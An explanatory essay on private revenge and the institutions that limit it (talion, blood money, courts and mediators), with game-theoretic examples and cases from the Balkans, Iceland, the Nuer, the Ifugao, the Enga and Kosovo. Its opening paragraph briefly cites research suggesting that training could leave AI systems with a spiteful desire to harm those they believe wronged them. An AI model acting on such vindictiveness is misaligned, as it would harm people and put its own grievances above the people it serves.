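# Lex talionis, blood money and state courts as limits on private vengeance

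## Private revenge and the ways to limit it

Private vengeance is harm that a victim or the victim's group, rather than a public authority, inflicts on a wrongdoer. People have relied on it where no court or police force would act for them, and a reputation for taking it can keep a family safe. It can also start a series of killings that neither side knows how to stop. Societies have tried many ways of limiting it. Some let an injured man take an eye for an eye and no more, a rule known as lex talionis, or talion. Some set blood money, a sum that a killer's family could pay to the family of the dead. Mediators carried offers between hostile households, and in much of the world state courts eventually claimed the sole right to punish. The worry now extends to artificial intelligence. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that training could leave AI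 systems with a desire to harm those they believe have wronged them.

In *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, the philosopher Rosebury (2009) uses "private" to mean "without legal authority". Brothers who hang a murderer in the market square therefore take private revenge even though they act in public, while a hangman acting on a judge's order does not. Rosebury defines revenge as a deliberate injury that someone inflicts out of resentment at an earlier injury, whether to himself or to another person. An act can meet this definition even if the avenger is calm, takes no pleasure in it and does no more harm than the original injury.

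Rosebury leaves out harm to people who did nothing, such as the wrongdoer's relatives, but custom in many societies allowed it. An avenger could strike a killer's brother or cousin, whose own kin might then feel bound to retaliate. A feud is a lasting hostile relation between two groups in which each retaliates for the other's killings or injuries.

### Why revenge can protect

In a society with no police, judges or jailers, the deterrent to aggression is the chance that the victim will retaliate. The legal scholar Posner (1980) starts from this point in *Retribution and Related Concepts of Punishment*, but notes that a dead victim cannot retaliate and a weak one may not dare to. He argues that most such societies dealt with this problem by making revenge a family duty. A family can outlive the victim, can usually raise more fighters than one man, and has a long future in which a reputation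 for retaliating may be useful.

It is still puzzling that anyone would take revenge, since it is dangerous and does not undo the wrong. Suppose a thief takes a cow, so that he gains 10 and the owner loses 10. If the owner takes revenge, the thief loses 15, and the owner loses another 6 in risk and trouble.

| What happens | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no revenge | +10 | −10 |
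| Wrong, then revenge | −5 | −16 |
| Wrong, revenge, then revenge for the revenge | −11 | −31 |

Once the cow is gone, the owner chooses between staying at home (−10) and taking revenge (−16). If he cares only about his own losses, and nobody else will ever hear what he did, he stays at home. A thief who foresees this will take the cow whatever the owner has threatened. The owner cannot make a credible threat, which is one that others believe he will carry out even though doing so would leave him worse off.

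A vindictive owner has a settled readiness to harm those who have wronged him, even when he gains nothing further by it. He puts some value on the thief's suffering for its own sake. If each unit of that suffering is worth more than 0.4 to him, the thief's loss of 15 outweighs the 6 he loses by retaliating, so he retaliates. A thief who knows this expects −5 from stealing the cow and 0 from leaving it alone, so he leaves it alone. The owner keeps his 10 and doesn't lose the 6.

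A victim's willingness to take revenge deters a thief only if the thief knows about it. If he puts the chance of revenge at *p*, theft is worth 10 − 15*p* to him, so he holds back only when *p* is above two thirds.

Posner describes such an owner as having an "unshakable policy of retaliation", one that he does not reconsider each time somebody attacks him. The economist Friedman makes the same point in *Feud Law*, where vengefulness looks like a passion that can easily get a man killed once he has been wronged, but gives others a reason to leave him alone before that happens. Posner suggests that people without enforceable contracts could be bound to retaliate by an inherited temper that shuts out calculation at the moment of injury, or by a culture that honours the man who answers every slight. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises a well-known book on the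 same idea by the economist Robert Frank, in which anger pushes people to punish cheats however much doing so harms them.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, tested some of this by having 294 people play a game much like the one above. The first player could share $20, leaving the second player the larger part, or could grab $10 more for herself. After a grab, the second player could accept the $1 to $5 that remained or destroy the whole sum, so that both got nothing. Players changed partners between rounds, so they had little chance to build a reputation. Even when second players could send no message beforehand, they destroyed the money after about 30% of grabs, and first players shared 41% of the time. If people cared only about money, nobody would destroy it and everybody would grab. When the second player could write to the first, sharing rose to 58%.

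Threats seem to account for most of that effect. In the simpler of two versions of the game, players who had threatened to punish did so after 43% of grabs, against 18% for players who had written something else. Dufwenberg and colleagues' explanation is that a threat raises the sender's own hopes of decent treatment, so a grab disappoints and angers him more. People chose their own messages, and those already inclined to punish may have threatened more often, but the link also held when the researchers compared the same players across rounds. Still, when a threat failed to deter a grab, the player who had made it backed down more than half the time.

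It is much less clear whether people are vengeful *because* vengefulness deters. Gintis (2013) argues that the reputation theories are implausible because revenge is common even where no reputation can come of it. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people do not consciously weigh deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. This objection doesn't affect the example, since the thief needs only to expect revenge, whatever its origin. But it is a reason not to assume that human vengefulness is well suited to deterrence. The model in *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) gives another reason for caution. In that model, a motive for vengeance makes both sides better off, but once people make mistakes in acting and in observing one another, there are two possible long-run outcomes. Either vengeful and mild types coexist and share the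 gains, or only the mild types survive and the gains disappear.

### Why it is dangerous

Vindictiveness leaves an owner worst off when it fails to deter a theft: he ends at −16, compared with −10 for a mild owner who doesn't retaliate. If a mild owner would certainly lose his cow, a vindictive owner does better only if his own chance of theft is below five in eight.

Revenge is worse when it falls on the wrong man. Suppose the owner blames his neighbour for a stranger's theft. The neighbour loses 15 for nothing, the owner ends at −16, and the stranger keeps his 10. Such mistakes also weaken the threat against people who might really steal, because staying honest no longer keeps a man safe. If a guilty man suffers revenge nine times in ten and an innocent one three times in ten, honesty lowers a man's expected loss from 13.5 to 4.5. That saves him 9, but theft brings in 10, so stealing leaves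 him better off by 1. Friedman puts this first among the problems that any system of private enforcement has to solve. The threat must be more believable against someone who has done wrong than against someone who has not, because otherwise it works just as well for extortion.

The last row of the table assumes that the thief or his family is as vindictive as the owner and can retaliate on the same terms. Each act of revenge destroys 21 in total, 15 for the person who suffers it and 6 for the person who takes it. After two acts by each side, the families have lost 84 between them over a cow worth 10, and the vindictiveness that was supposed to prevent the theft gives neither family a reason to stop. Billingsley and Losin (2017) point out in *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* that revenge can also end a relationship that would have gone on benefiting both people for years, a loss the table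 leaves out.

Nothing in the wish for revenge limits its severity. Posner points out that killing a wrongdoer is often safer for the avenger than wounding him, since a dead man cannot retaliate or testify, though his family can still retaliate. Such severity may deter offences very well. Where men kill over spitting, for example, there is probably little spitting. Posner objects that the penalty is far out of proportion to the offence and invites retaliation.

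We can learn little about these dangers from the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues. Everyone could see who had grabbed, and the game ended with the punishment, so nobody could punish the wrong person or strike back.

A killing does not always lead to a revenge killing, though. Friedman, drawing on the historian Altina Waller, counts only six killings that came directly from the conflict between the Hatfields and McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia, even though theirs is the standard American example of a feud without end. After a party of Hatfields killed three McCoys in 1882, the McCoys went to court, and five years passed without violence. The killing resumed only after a new governor of Kentucky had taken up the case, offered rewards and begun extradition proceedings. People often want a way out of a feud, but they need one that does not make them look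 weak.

### What an institution can do

An institution can limit private revenge by capping the harm done in return, setting a payment for the injury, helping the sides settle, punishing the wrongdoer on the victim's behalf, or preventing the original wrong. Institutions usually combine several of these.

A cap limits how much harm an avenger may inflict. Under a strict eye for an eye, a thief who gains 10 by stealing a cow loses 10, the harm he caused. This only cancels his profit, so it deters theft only if punishment is nearly certain. If half of all thieves escape, the penalty must reach 20 to cancel a gain of 10, a calculation Posner takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Posner thinks small early societies did catch most wrongdoers, which would make equal penalties reasonable there. A cap also needs a second rule that forbids the punished man's family to take revenge in turn, because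 otherwise it only reduces the harm done in each round of the feud.

A price turns the injury into a debt. If the thief pays the owner 12, the thief ends at −2 and the owner at +2, and nobody has destroyed anything. The thief would rather pay 12 than lose 15, but he may have no reason to pay if he does not fear losing the 15. The Scholar's Stage's *Vengeance As Justice* quotes, from the historian William Ian Miller, a medieval Icelandic saga in which the threat of revenge secures payment. A group of Norwegians owed a man named Skæring a fixed award for a severed hand. His protector Gudmund offered to pay the award himself, then choose a Norwegian of equal standing and cut off that man's hand, for which they could pay as little as they liked. The Norwegians paid the original sum at once.

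Even people who can afford the price may refuse to pay it. Friedman argues that someone who pays despite believing himself in the right marks himself as an easy target, because he has shown that he will pay under pressure. A respected outsider can remove this difficulty by acting as mediator, since a man who accepts the outsider's terms has not given in to his enemy. In the historical cases, the mediator helped the sides to settle but had no power to compel them.

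A court changes more when it punishes on the victim's behalf. By inflicting the 15 itself, it spares the victim both the 6 and the need to be feared. Its officials are paid to punish, so they do not have to be angry. Many early courts did much less. They gave a verdict and left the winner to enforce it, which helped direct revenge at the right person but still required somebody to take it.

Prevention reduces both the expected gain from crime and the number of wrongs to avenge. For example, a watchman who stops four thefts in five cuts a thief's expected gain from 10 to 2.

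To tell whether an institution such as lex talionis, blood money or state courts reduced revenge, we need a count of acts of revenge before and after it was introduced, or a comparison with similar places that lacked it. Few early societies left records that allow either. A law code is weak evidence, because a society could have a rule against excessive revenge and still have a great deal of it.

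The other question is whether the institution replaced the threat of revenge or depended on it. One test is whether a victim still gets compensation, or sees the offender punished, when everyone knows that he will never strike back and has no relatives who would. If so, the institution has replaced the threat. In Skæring's case, it would have failed this test without Gudmund. The two questions can have different answers, since blood money might prevent most killings in a district while depending entirely on the fear of them. Modern courts pass the test fairly well, though perhaps not perfectly. Posner observes that victims report crimes and testify without pay, even though this hardly protects them from the next crime, and he takes this as some evidence that the desire to retaliate still motivates them.

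## Blood feud under rules in Montenegro, northern Albania and Iceland

In Montenegro, northern Albania and medieval Iceland, a family that lost a man to violence could not count on police to arrest the killer. The family usually dealt with him itself, under rules about whom it could attack, when it had to hold back and how the feud could end. The Ottoman Empire ruled the Montenegrin interior from about 1500, and Venice held much of the coast until 1797, but both left most killings to be settled by local custom.

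### Montenegro

Montenegrin households belonged to clans, and clans to tribes. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm did fieldwork in Montenegro in the 1960s, and his book *Blood Revenge* made Montenegrin feuds widely known. Ergaver's *First My Brother, Then a Blood-Taker, Then My Brother Forever* (2017) combines Boehm's work with old peace treaties and a nineteenth-century survey of customs.

Many feuds began with offenses much smaller than a killing. One clan's animals damaged another's fields, two clans claimed the same pasture, or men from different tribes met on the road and traded insults until they fought. The chieftains of both clans were then supposed to meet on their border and agree on a payment. But an unanswered injury made a clan look weak, so it often preferred to injure somebody in return.

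After a killing, every man in the killer's clan was a possible target. Custom forbade both sides from hurting women, children or old people, and from poisoning shared water. Avenging an accident was dishonourable, so a dying man told his family how he had been wounded.

The killer's clan first stayed indoors for at least a day, as a sign of fear and respect. Its men could not safely ask for a truce themselves, so chieftains went to the dead man's house on their behalf, and kept going back until the head of the household let them in. They never used the word "truce", but asked him to join the two households through godparenthood. Women sometimes came too, bringing babies in cradles. The babies stood for future ties between the clans, but they also showed that the killer's clan had enough children to survive more revenge.

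If the head of the household agreed, he shook hands on a truce of fixed length and swore an oath. The truce also needed a guarantor, a respected man on good terms with both families. He took no payment, staked his reputation on the truce and had to kill anyone who broke it.

During the truce each side chose the same number of arbiters, commonly 24 in all for a killing. The arbiters questioned both sides and drew up an account of the deaths, wounds and damage. In February 1643 arbiters used this process to settle a feud between the Paštrovići, a group of coastal clans under Venetian protection, and their Montenegrin neighbours. They set the payments in perper, a unit of account worth half a gold ducat, and required the families to form sworn brotherhoods and godparent ties.

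| Harm | Settlement |
|---|---|
| Wife of a Montenegrin captain killed | Paštrovići pay 600 perper; 4 brotherhoods and 24 godparent ties |
| Man of the Paštrovići killed | Montenegrins pay 900 perper; 4 brotherhoods and 24 godparent ties |
| Man of the Paštrovići wounded | Montenegrins pay 150 perper |
| One man wounded on each side | No payment; 2 brotherhoods and 2 godparent ties |

The payments totaled 1,650 perper, and the officials and arbiters were entitled to a third. The first entry is the death of a woman, whom custom should have protected. Killings could cancel each other out, as wounds did. In an 1829 case, the arbiters set a killing against the revenge for it and charged only for a wound and some damaged property.

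Money alone did not end a feud. In 1890, in the Grbalj district near the coast, a killer's son named Jovo Bojković owed the dead man's family about 163 Venetian gold coins and a feast for some 300 people. He also had to crawl towards the dead man's son, barefoot and in his undergarment, with the killer's rifle hanging from his neck. The dead man's son ran to lift him up, took off the rifle and embraced him. Such a ritual let a man give up his revenge with little risk of looking weak.

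### Northern Albania

The rules of northern Albania are known as the Kanun of Lekë Dukagjini, a body of customary law that tradition links to a fifteenth-century nobleman. People passed it on orally until a Franciscan priest, Shtjefën Gjeçovi, wrote it down in the early twentieth century. Çitaku, Çeku and Emini's *Blood Feud in “Leke Dukagjini Code” (Kanuni i Lekë Dukagjinit)* cites the scholar Franz Nopcsa, who thought Gjeçovi's version reflected what the northern clergy wanted, and the Albanian professor Syrja Pupovci, who thought it exaggerated the Church's privileges. Gjeçovi's text is better evidence of how people thought feuds should be conducted than of what feuding families did.

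Liability is the clearest example. Articles 898 and 899 allow revenge on the killer alone and forbid the dead man's family to pursue the killer's brothers, nephews or cousins. Sadiku (2014), in *A Tradition of Honor, Hospitality and Blood Feuds*, quotes the maxim "the blood follows the finger" and writes that relatives became targets only later. They were targets by the twentieth century. Resta (2015), in *Vendetta. Theory and practice of conflicts resolution*, describes feuds in which the killer's whole lineage was liable for the death. Whole families shut themselves up at home because avengers did not observe the limit in article 899.

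According to Ahmeti, in *The criminal law in the “Kanun of Lekë Dukagjini”*, a killer had to tell the public and the victim's family what he had done. This made the family less likely to blame the wrong man. If he mutilated the body, he had to answer for two murders. A man who took revenge on someone else's behalf without authority lost his house and livestock and had to leave the area with his family.

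Women, children, priests, the old, the sick and the mentally ill were exempt from revenge, though a woman had to take it if no man was left in the house. Someone who killed by accident owed only money, but he had to hide while "the blood is hot", in the Kanun's phrase, until mediators confirmed that he had meant no harm.

The Kanun also limited the number of deaths. A family could take only one life for each life it lost, and if it took two, it owed a life in return. If two men killed each other in the same fight, the matter was closed. If one died and the other was only wounded, a payment made up the difference.

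A truce was called a *besa*, which also means a pledge or word of honour. Without one, the killer's family stayed indoors. The killer's side could first ask for 24 hours, during which the killer attended his victim's funeral and ate with the mourners. The village could then ask for another 30 days, which let the killer and his male relatives leave the house and gave the elders time to find out what had happened. A longer truce needed the help of friends or relatives of both sides.

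Killing a man during a truce cost much more than an ordinary killing. Ergaver gives the customary price of a man's life as six purses of 500 silver coins each, although families often paid nine to twelve. During a truce, the price was 22 purses, and the killer's clan also owed 100 rams and an ox. The killer's community also destroyed three houses belonging to his closest relatives, along with their fields, and took their livestock.

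A host had to protect any guest, even an enemy. If a killer walked into the house of the family that was hunting him, they could not harm him until he had reached another house. If somebody killed a guest under a host's protection, the host had to avenge him. These rules could save a fugitive's life, but they could also widen a feud, because the guest's killer then faced vengeance from the host's family as well as the guest's own.

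These rules did not help when families refused to use them. Resta records a feud in southern Albania in the first half of the twentieth century that began when six brothers and some shepherds from a nearby village claimed the same pasture. One of the brothers killed the shepherds' father. The shepherds shot one of the brothers dead and refused a 24-hour truce. The remaining brothers also refused a truce, killed one of the dead father's sons and left his body under a pile of stones, which was a grave insult. The authorities then arrested two of the brothers, one of whom died in prison. After the Second World War, the communist government proposed peace, and the families could accept it because each had lost two men. They counted the brother who died in prison, since he was there because of the feud.

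### Iceland

Norwegians settled Iceland in the late ninth century. From about 930 they had a general assembly with laws and courts, but no king, army or police. As Friedman describes it, a man who had been wronged sued, and the court might award him fifty ounces of silver, but it sent nobody to collect them. If the defendant did not pay, he became an outlaw. The victim could then lawfully kill him, and nobody could lawfully feed, shelter or defend him.

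An outlaw with many friends might still hope to fight off his attackers, but any friend who injured one would face a new lawsuit and probably lose it. If the friend refused to pay the damages, the injured man's relatives joined the coalition against him. Each clash therefore tended to weaken the outlaw's side and strengthen the victim's.

A killing gave the dead man's relatives a claim of the same kind. They could settle out of court or, if the offer was too low, have the killer outlawed.

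Victims could also transfer their claims. Friedman gives the example of an old man without allies, who is likely to be beaten up on his way to court if he sues someone with half a dozen friends. He can hand the claim to a stronger neighbour, who pursues it and shares the money with him. If they split 50 ounces equally, the old man receives 25 instead of nothing, and the offender still pays 50.

The system ended between 1262 and 1264, when the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. Historians usually explain this by the growing power of a few families. The chieftains appointed the judges, and their offices could be sold or inherited. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families had acquired most of these offices. They fought one another for decades, while King Hákon of Norway recruited some of their leaders as his own men. Outlawry had worked because an outlaw's neighbours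 together were stronger than he was. But they were often weaker than a chieftain who could raise hundreds of fighters, and the courts had no one else to enforce their judgments.

### Friedman's four requirements

Friedman argues that any feud system must aim the threat of revenge at real wrongdoers, give victims a way to commit to carrying it out, protect the weak as well as the strong, and give the two sides a way to stop. He thinks real feud systems have solved all four problems, but these three societies did so unevenly.

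Iceland did best at directing the threat of revenge at wrongdoers. After a verdict, everyone knew whose side it was safe to take, so a man who had won in court could make a credible threat where a mere bully could not. Montenegrin arbiters also heard both sides, though often after years of fighting. The Kanun was much less effective where honour was at stake. A man who was called a liar in front of others, or spat at, could take revenge without going to the elders or waiting for a judgment, which made him the judge in his own case. Collective liability made the problem worse, because a killer's cousin was in danger however well he behaved. The danger gave him a reason to restrain his relatives beforehand, but that was of little use when a fight broke out on the road.

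All three societies punished men who backed down. Edith Durham, a British traveller whom Sadiku quotes, reported that Albanians treated a man who had not cleansed his honour as an outcast, and in the end passed him his glass of brandy behind their backs. An Icelander who let a wrong go also lost status, but he had more to gain by acting. A successful claim could bring him a good deal of silver. He could also gain status by making a wrongdoer pay when the victim was somebody else, which may be part of the reason Gudmund took such trouble over Skæring's hand. An Icelander therefore needed a vindictive disposition less than an Albanian did, because he could have good reasons to pursue a wrongdoer without being angry.

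The weak did less well in the Balkans than in Iceland. The Kanun put the same price on every man's life, good or bad, but strength still affected how much a family could get. In neighbouring Herzegovina, according to Ergaver, a dead man's family usually received between 100 and 300 talers (large silver coins), but a large and strong clan could get up to 600. Part of the payment was evidently for not taking revenge. Iceland's transferable claims came closest to protecting a victim whom nobody feared, but he still had to find a neighbour who could threaten the offender in his place, and who was strong enough to win and not on good terms with the offender.

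The hardest part of a feud was ending it. Icelanders could submit their dispute to a respected arbiter who was also powerful, so anyone who rejected his terms made a dangerous enemy. Balkan reconciliation ceremonies were more elaborate but tended to come late. Albanian tribes usually began to mediate after several rounds of revenge. Resta found that families rarely made a full peace, and then only after many murders.

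The rule of one life for one life can end a feud only if both sides accept that the last killing settled the matter. According to the historian Guy Halsall, whom Friedman quotes, the first act of revenge ended the feud in parts of early medieval Europe. If the avengers had followed the correct procedure, the other side had little right to feel aggrieved. Albanian families did not always accept this. In *EH (blood feuds) Albania CG* (2012), a British asylum ruling, the Upper Tribunal describes each revenge killing as requiring another in return, potentially until no men are left in either clan.

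### Did feud keep order?

Boehm saw the feud as a way of managing conflict. In his view, the rules allowed Montenegrins to respond to a killing without all-out war against their neighbours, and gave them a known way to end the feud.

Other anthropologists have doubted that feud counts as law at all, and Bardhoshi (2016) reviews their objections in *Ethics on Kanun studies*. Adamson Hoebel held that feud settles nothing, because the retaliatory killings do not stop. Paul Bohannan called it "a faulty jural mechanism" for much the same reason, and A. R. Radcliffe-Brown objected that there was no recognised authority to settle the dispute. Bardhoshi replies that Albanians shared rules about feud, felt bound by them and punished people who broke them, for instance by shunning them. This is a good answer to the view that feud is lawless private violence, but it does not answer Hoebel, since people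 could follow shared rules and still go on killing one another.

Keith Otterbein, another anthropologist, asked in discussing Boehm's book whether feuding resolves disputes or continues them. The Montenegrin records give some support to both views. The feud that the arbiters settled in 1643 had grown out of a land sale in the late 1570s, so the dispute had lasted some 65 years. Another feud, between the Njeguši clan and a Venetian village, brought nearly two decades of raids and deaths before the sides made peace in 1620.

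Ergaver blames outside rulers for much of this delay. From 1603 the sultan issued decrees that treated the Njeguši feud purely as a dispute over land ownership. The Njeguši ignored them, apparently because they also wanted compensation for their dead and wounded. When peace came, they gave up those claims, and the damage from their raids counted as their compensation. Ergaver is probably right that no settlement could last if it left out the dead. But local custom had not ended the feud either, and it was the Venetian governor who finally opened negotiations. In 1693 another governor had to order the reluctant Paštrovići to make peace with Grbalj. It is hard to tell how well the custom would have worked without a nearby state that wanted its roads open.

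The number of deaths would be a better measure, but most accounts count the dead feud by feud. First Things' *Art of the Feud* lists controlled violence as a typical feature of feud, with fewer than ten deaths in almost any single encounter. The Albanian dispute over pasture killed four men, including the one who died in prison. Even when each feud killed few people, a district could still be very dangerous if many of its families were feuding at once.

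In a 1979 article on the Icelandic system, Friedman estimated that killings in its last half-century, when Icelanders thought the violence intolerable, were about as common per head as murders in the United States when he wrote, or roughly 10 per 100,000 people a year. If he is right, the system was not especially deadly even while it was failing. But the estimate depends on medieval narratives, whose authors were more likely to record the death of a chieftain's follower in battle than that of a farmhand in a quarrel.

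## Mediators who cannot compel: the Nuer, the Ifugao, the Enga and Kosovo

Two families in a feud may both want to stop, but each may fear looking weak if it says so first. In the example of the stolen cow, each family would lose 21 if both sides took revenge once more. If a family that gives way looks weak and can expect to lose 30 to later aggressors, it will go on fighting. A mediator can change this without threatening anyone. If he lets the family say that it gave way to him and not to its enemy, the loss might fall to 10, and peace becomes the better choice. But he will fail with a family that loses little by fighting or expects to win.

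### The leopard-skin chief

The Nuer are cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. They had no ruler or court that could judge a killing, but they had leopard-skin chiefs, men from certain families who wore a leopard skin and had a ritual tie to the earth. In *The Nuer* (1940), the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard describes the usual course of a settlement rather than one particular case. He relied mostly on what Nuer told him and attended settlement talks only once.

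The killer goes straight to a chief's home. Nuer believe the dead man's blood has entered him, so he may not eat or drink until the chief has cut his arm with a fishing spear to let it out. He then stays as the chief's guest. Nobody may shed blood in a chief's homestead, so the dead man's relatives can only watch for the killer to come out. It would shame them to make no attempt on his life, but they do not try very hard.

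Some weeks later, after the funeral rites, the chief finds out what cattle the killer's family owns and whether it will pay. He then asks the dead man's family to accept cattle for the life. They refuse as a matter of honour. Distant relatives, who will get none of the cattle and so have less need to look proud, urge them to accept. If the family still holds out, the chief may rub ashes on the back of an ox and declare that many of them will die seeking revenge. When he raises his spear to kill the ox, one of the family catches his arm and tells him that they will take the cattle, insisting that they are doing it only to honour him.

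Evans-Pritchard did not think fear of the curse produced the settlement. The family knew the threat was coming and encouraged the chief to take it as far as he could, so that nobody could accuse them of failing their kinsman. He compares the talks to "a game in which everybody knows the rules".

The compensation was in theory 40 to 50 cattle, though the debt could take years to settle. Once the killer's side had delivered about 20, the families held ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's relatives could move around without much fear of ambush. The chief delivered the cattle himself because the killer's family did not dare to. He received two animals and gave one to a kinsman who helped him. He often gave the other to the killer towards the debt, which left him with nothing in return for weeks of hospitality.

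When each side had lost a man, each family still paid the other perhaps 20 head of cattle, whereas in Montenegro the deaths could cancel out. The dead man's family used some of the cattle to marry a wife in his name, so that her children would count as his heirs, and his relatives prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him. The payment brought peace for a time, but Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends". For years afterwards the killer's close relatives avoided the dead man's, especially at dances, where an accidental knock could start a fight.

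### Whether the chief had power

In Evans-Pritchard's view, the chief had no power over the families. He could not make anyone pay or accept cattle, he did not judge who was in the right, and he had no strong body of kinsmen behind him. The anthropologist Greuel disputed this in 1971, arguing that a chief could mobilise a coalition of people who wanted the feud settled, and that this was political power even if it was surrounded by ritual.

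Some of Evans-Pritchard's own evidence fits Greuel's view. The dead man's distant relatives took the chief's side in the talks. In lesser disputes, a chief could in effect curse a man who rejected his decision by handing him his leopard skin, but he probably did this only when everyone else, including the man's own elders, had accepted the decision. A chief who could feed a fugitive for weeks and give away a cow was also not poor. Still, there is no sign that a chief could raise such a coalition unless people already wanted peace. Greuel seems right that a stubborn family faced real pressure, and Evans-Pritchard seems right that the chief could not create that pressure at will.

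In his 1955 essay "The Peace in the Feud", the anthropologist Max Gluckman had already suggested where the pressure to settle came from. Nuer had to marry outside their own clan, and many of them lived away from their father's relatives. A man might therefore have his wife's or mother's family on the other side of a feud. People in this position lost something whichever side struck next, so they pressed both sides to settle.

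The pattern of settlements is what Gluckman would expect. Within a village, men fought with clubs because a death by spear could split the community, and a killer's family often handed over a cow at once. If a man speared somebody from a nearby village, his village sent over the spear, for magical treatment of the wound, and a sheep for sacrifice. Even if the victim died, his relatives usually accepted cattle without much reluctance. Feuds between large sections of a tribe often went unsettled. According to Evans-Pritchard (1940), in *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, there was no settlement between tribes because nobody offered or asked for compensation.

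Evans-Pritchard, however, thought that people paid compensation chiefly because they feared violence from the injured man and his relatives. This fear also weakened with distance, because a neighbour is easier to kill. The Nuer evidence therefore cannot show whether neighbours settled because of fear or because of close ties. Close ties also do not always prevent a feud. *Feud narratives* (Mustafa and Young, 2008) found that 28% of the feud incidents it documented in the Shala Valley of northern Albania were killings of the killer's own kin.

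By the time Evans-Pritchard wrote, fear of intervention by the colonial government deterred some fights between villages, and the government had recently introduced courts that settled some disputes. *A Manual of Nuer Law* (1954) describes how a system of law based on the customary procedures developed in the government's chiefs' courts.

### The Ifugao go-between

The Ifugao grow rice on mountain terraces in the northern Philippines. R. F. Barton, an American who taught there, described their go-between, the *monkalun*, in *Ifugao Law* (1919). The go-between was not a close relative of either side, and he earned a fee. While he worked, the two sides broke off direct contact. He went back and forth between them, flattering and scolding, and tried to lower one side's demand and raise the other's offer until the two matched.

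If the accused man ran away or wanted to fight, the go-between could follow him into his house, sit down in front of him, war knife in hand, and make him listen. He could force a hearing but not an agreement. When talks failed, he declared a truce and withdrew. An accused man who refused a reasonable offer knew that once the truce ended, the injured side could seize property or attack with the spear.

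Barton's go-between was more useful in disputes over debt, theft or adultery than after a murder, which the dead man's family usually answered with another killing. He probably saved more lives by preventing feuds than by ending them.

### Guns and customary courts among the Enga

The Enga of highland Papua New Guinea number about half a million and live in clans of up to 1,000 people. A clan that ignores an injury looks weak, so a stolen pig can lead to a war. From about 1850, clans made peace by giving pigs and other valuables to their enemies. A branch of the state-approved village courts, set up in 1982 as Operation Mekim Save, let local leaders arrange such settlements between groups.

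In 1990 young men began to fight with shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, and clans hired gunmen. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) reports that armed youths told an elder trying to settle a fight that his day had "come and gone".

In *Toward peace*, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate, studied what followed, using data on 501 recent wars, 129 customary court sessions and warfare before colonial rule. They also did more than 300 interviews, according to IIRP, an institute that promotes restorative justice. They found that wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010. That is about 240 a year, or roughly 50 to 60 per 100,000 people, at least five times the rate Friedman estimated for the violent last half-century of the Icelandic commonwealth.

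| Period | Average deaths per Enga war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The share of wars with five or fewer deaths rose from 23% in 1991–95 to 74% in 2006–10. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so clans learned to stop their wars sooner before they began to fight fewer of them.

The courts seem to have helped. In the court for disputes between groups, 98% of cases ended in a compensation order, a mediated payment or an agreement to negotiate. In the state's district courts only 10% ended in a fine or jail, because witnesses stayed away or the parties took the case back to the customary court. However, the 98% figure counts agreements and does not measure how many clans paid in full or how many wars started again.

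It is also hard to say how much of the peace the courts caused. They had existed since 1982 and did not stop the slaughter of the 1990s. Wiessner puts economic exhaustion first among the reasons for peace, because people had lost their land and could see that war gained them nothing. She says Christianity then gave them a further reason to stop. Without a similar district that had no such courts, we cannot separate these causes. I would not give the courts the main credit, since they probably worked because clans already wanted to stop fighting.

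A second study, Wiessner's (2020) *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, analysed 333 ordinary disputes from three village courts between 2008 and 2019, mostly about marriage, property, land and assault. In 46% of them, somebody had already retaliated violently. The magistrates never called the police or recommended jail. Both sides were satisfied with the decision in 56% of the cases for which she reports this.

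Wiessner followed up 42 payments. The wrongdoer's side paid more than the court had ordered in 27 cases and less in ten. In three more, the parties settled privately for far more than the court could order. No assault victim received less than the court had ordered. One reason people paid more is that the law capped awards at 1,000 kina, about $330, which people often thought too little. Relatives and neighbours also added money to keep the peace. Of those who helped wrongdoers to pay, 39% were distant relatives or not related at all. The magistrates could not punish troublemakers, but repeat offenders found fewer people to help them pay, and in three cases nobody helped.

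Killings go to the court for disputes between groups rather than to village courts. Wiessner counted 48 murders and 50 tribal conflicts among 533 complaints there. This court has no legal authority over murder, but it hears such cases when people refuse to take them to a formal court.

The peace did not last. Wiessner and Pupu had warned in 2012 that discontented young men and disputes over natural resources could bring a new round of war. On 18 February 2024 at least 49 people died in an ambush and battle in Enga. According to ACLED, which tracks armed conflict, as many as 17 tribes reportedly took part, along with hired gunmen. Devpolicy's *Enga tribal violence* (2024) puts deaths in the previous year at 60 and reports up to 30 more in later clashes at Porgera. These counts are rough because Papua New Guinea lacks reliable figures even for murder (USIP, 2024). In June 2026 the provincial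 police were again asking communities to leave killings to the law (Jimal, 2026, *ENGA PPC SAYS THE LAW WILL TAKE ITS COURSE FOLLOWING KILLINGS*). Two months later the governor backed a national gun amnesty (Dumavi, 2026, *IPATAS BACKS GUN AMNESTY IN ENGA PROVINCE*).

### The Kosovo campaign

In Kosovo, mediators set out to end hundreds of feuds. Serbia had stripped this mostly Albanian province of its autonomy in 1989, and police had killed Albanian demonstrators. In early 1990 a group of students, some of them former political prisoners, began visiting feuding families. Anton Çetta, a respected folklorist, became their leader. They asked families that had a death to avenge under the Kanun to forgive the killing without payment, in the name of the people, the youth and the flag.

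This appeal changed how forgiveness reflected on a family, because a man who gave up his revenge in front of a cheering crowd had made a sacrifice for the nation, and nobody could easily call him a coward. Activists often call feud "brother killing", which, as Mustafa and Young observe, treats all members of an ethnic group as kin. On 1 May 1990 a crowd of well over 100,000, by most estimates, gathered near the town of Deçan to watch families forgive one another. When the authorities banned such gatherings, the mediators carried on in private houses. By 1992 they had settled about 1,000 feuds over killings, according to the usual estimates.

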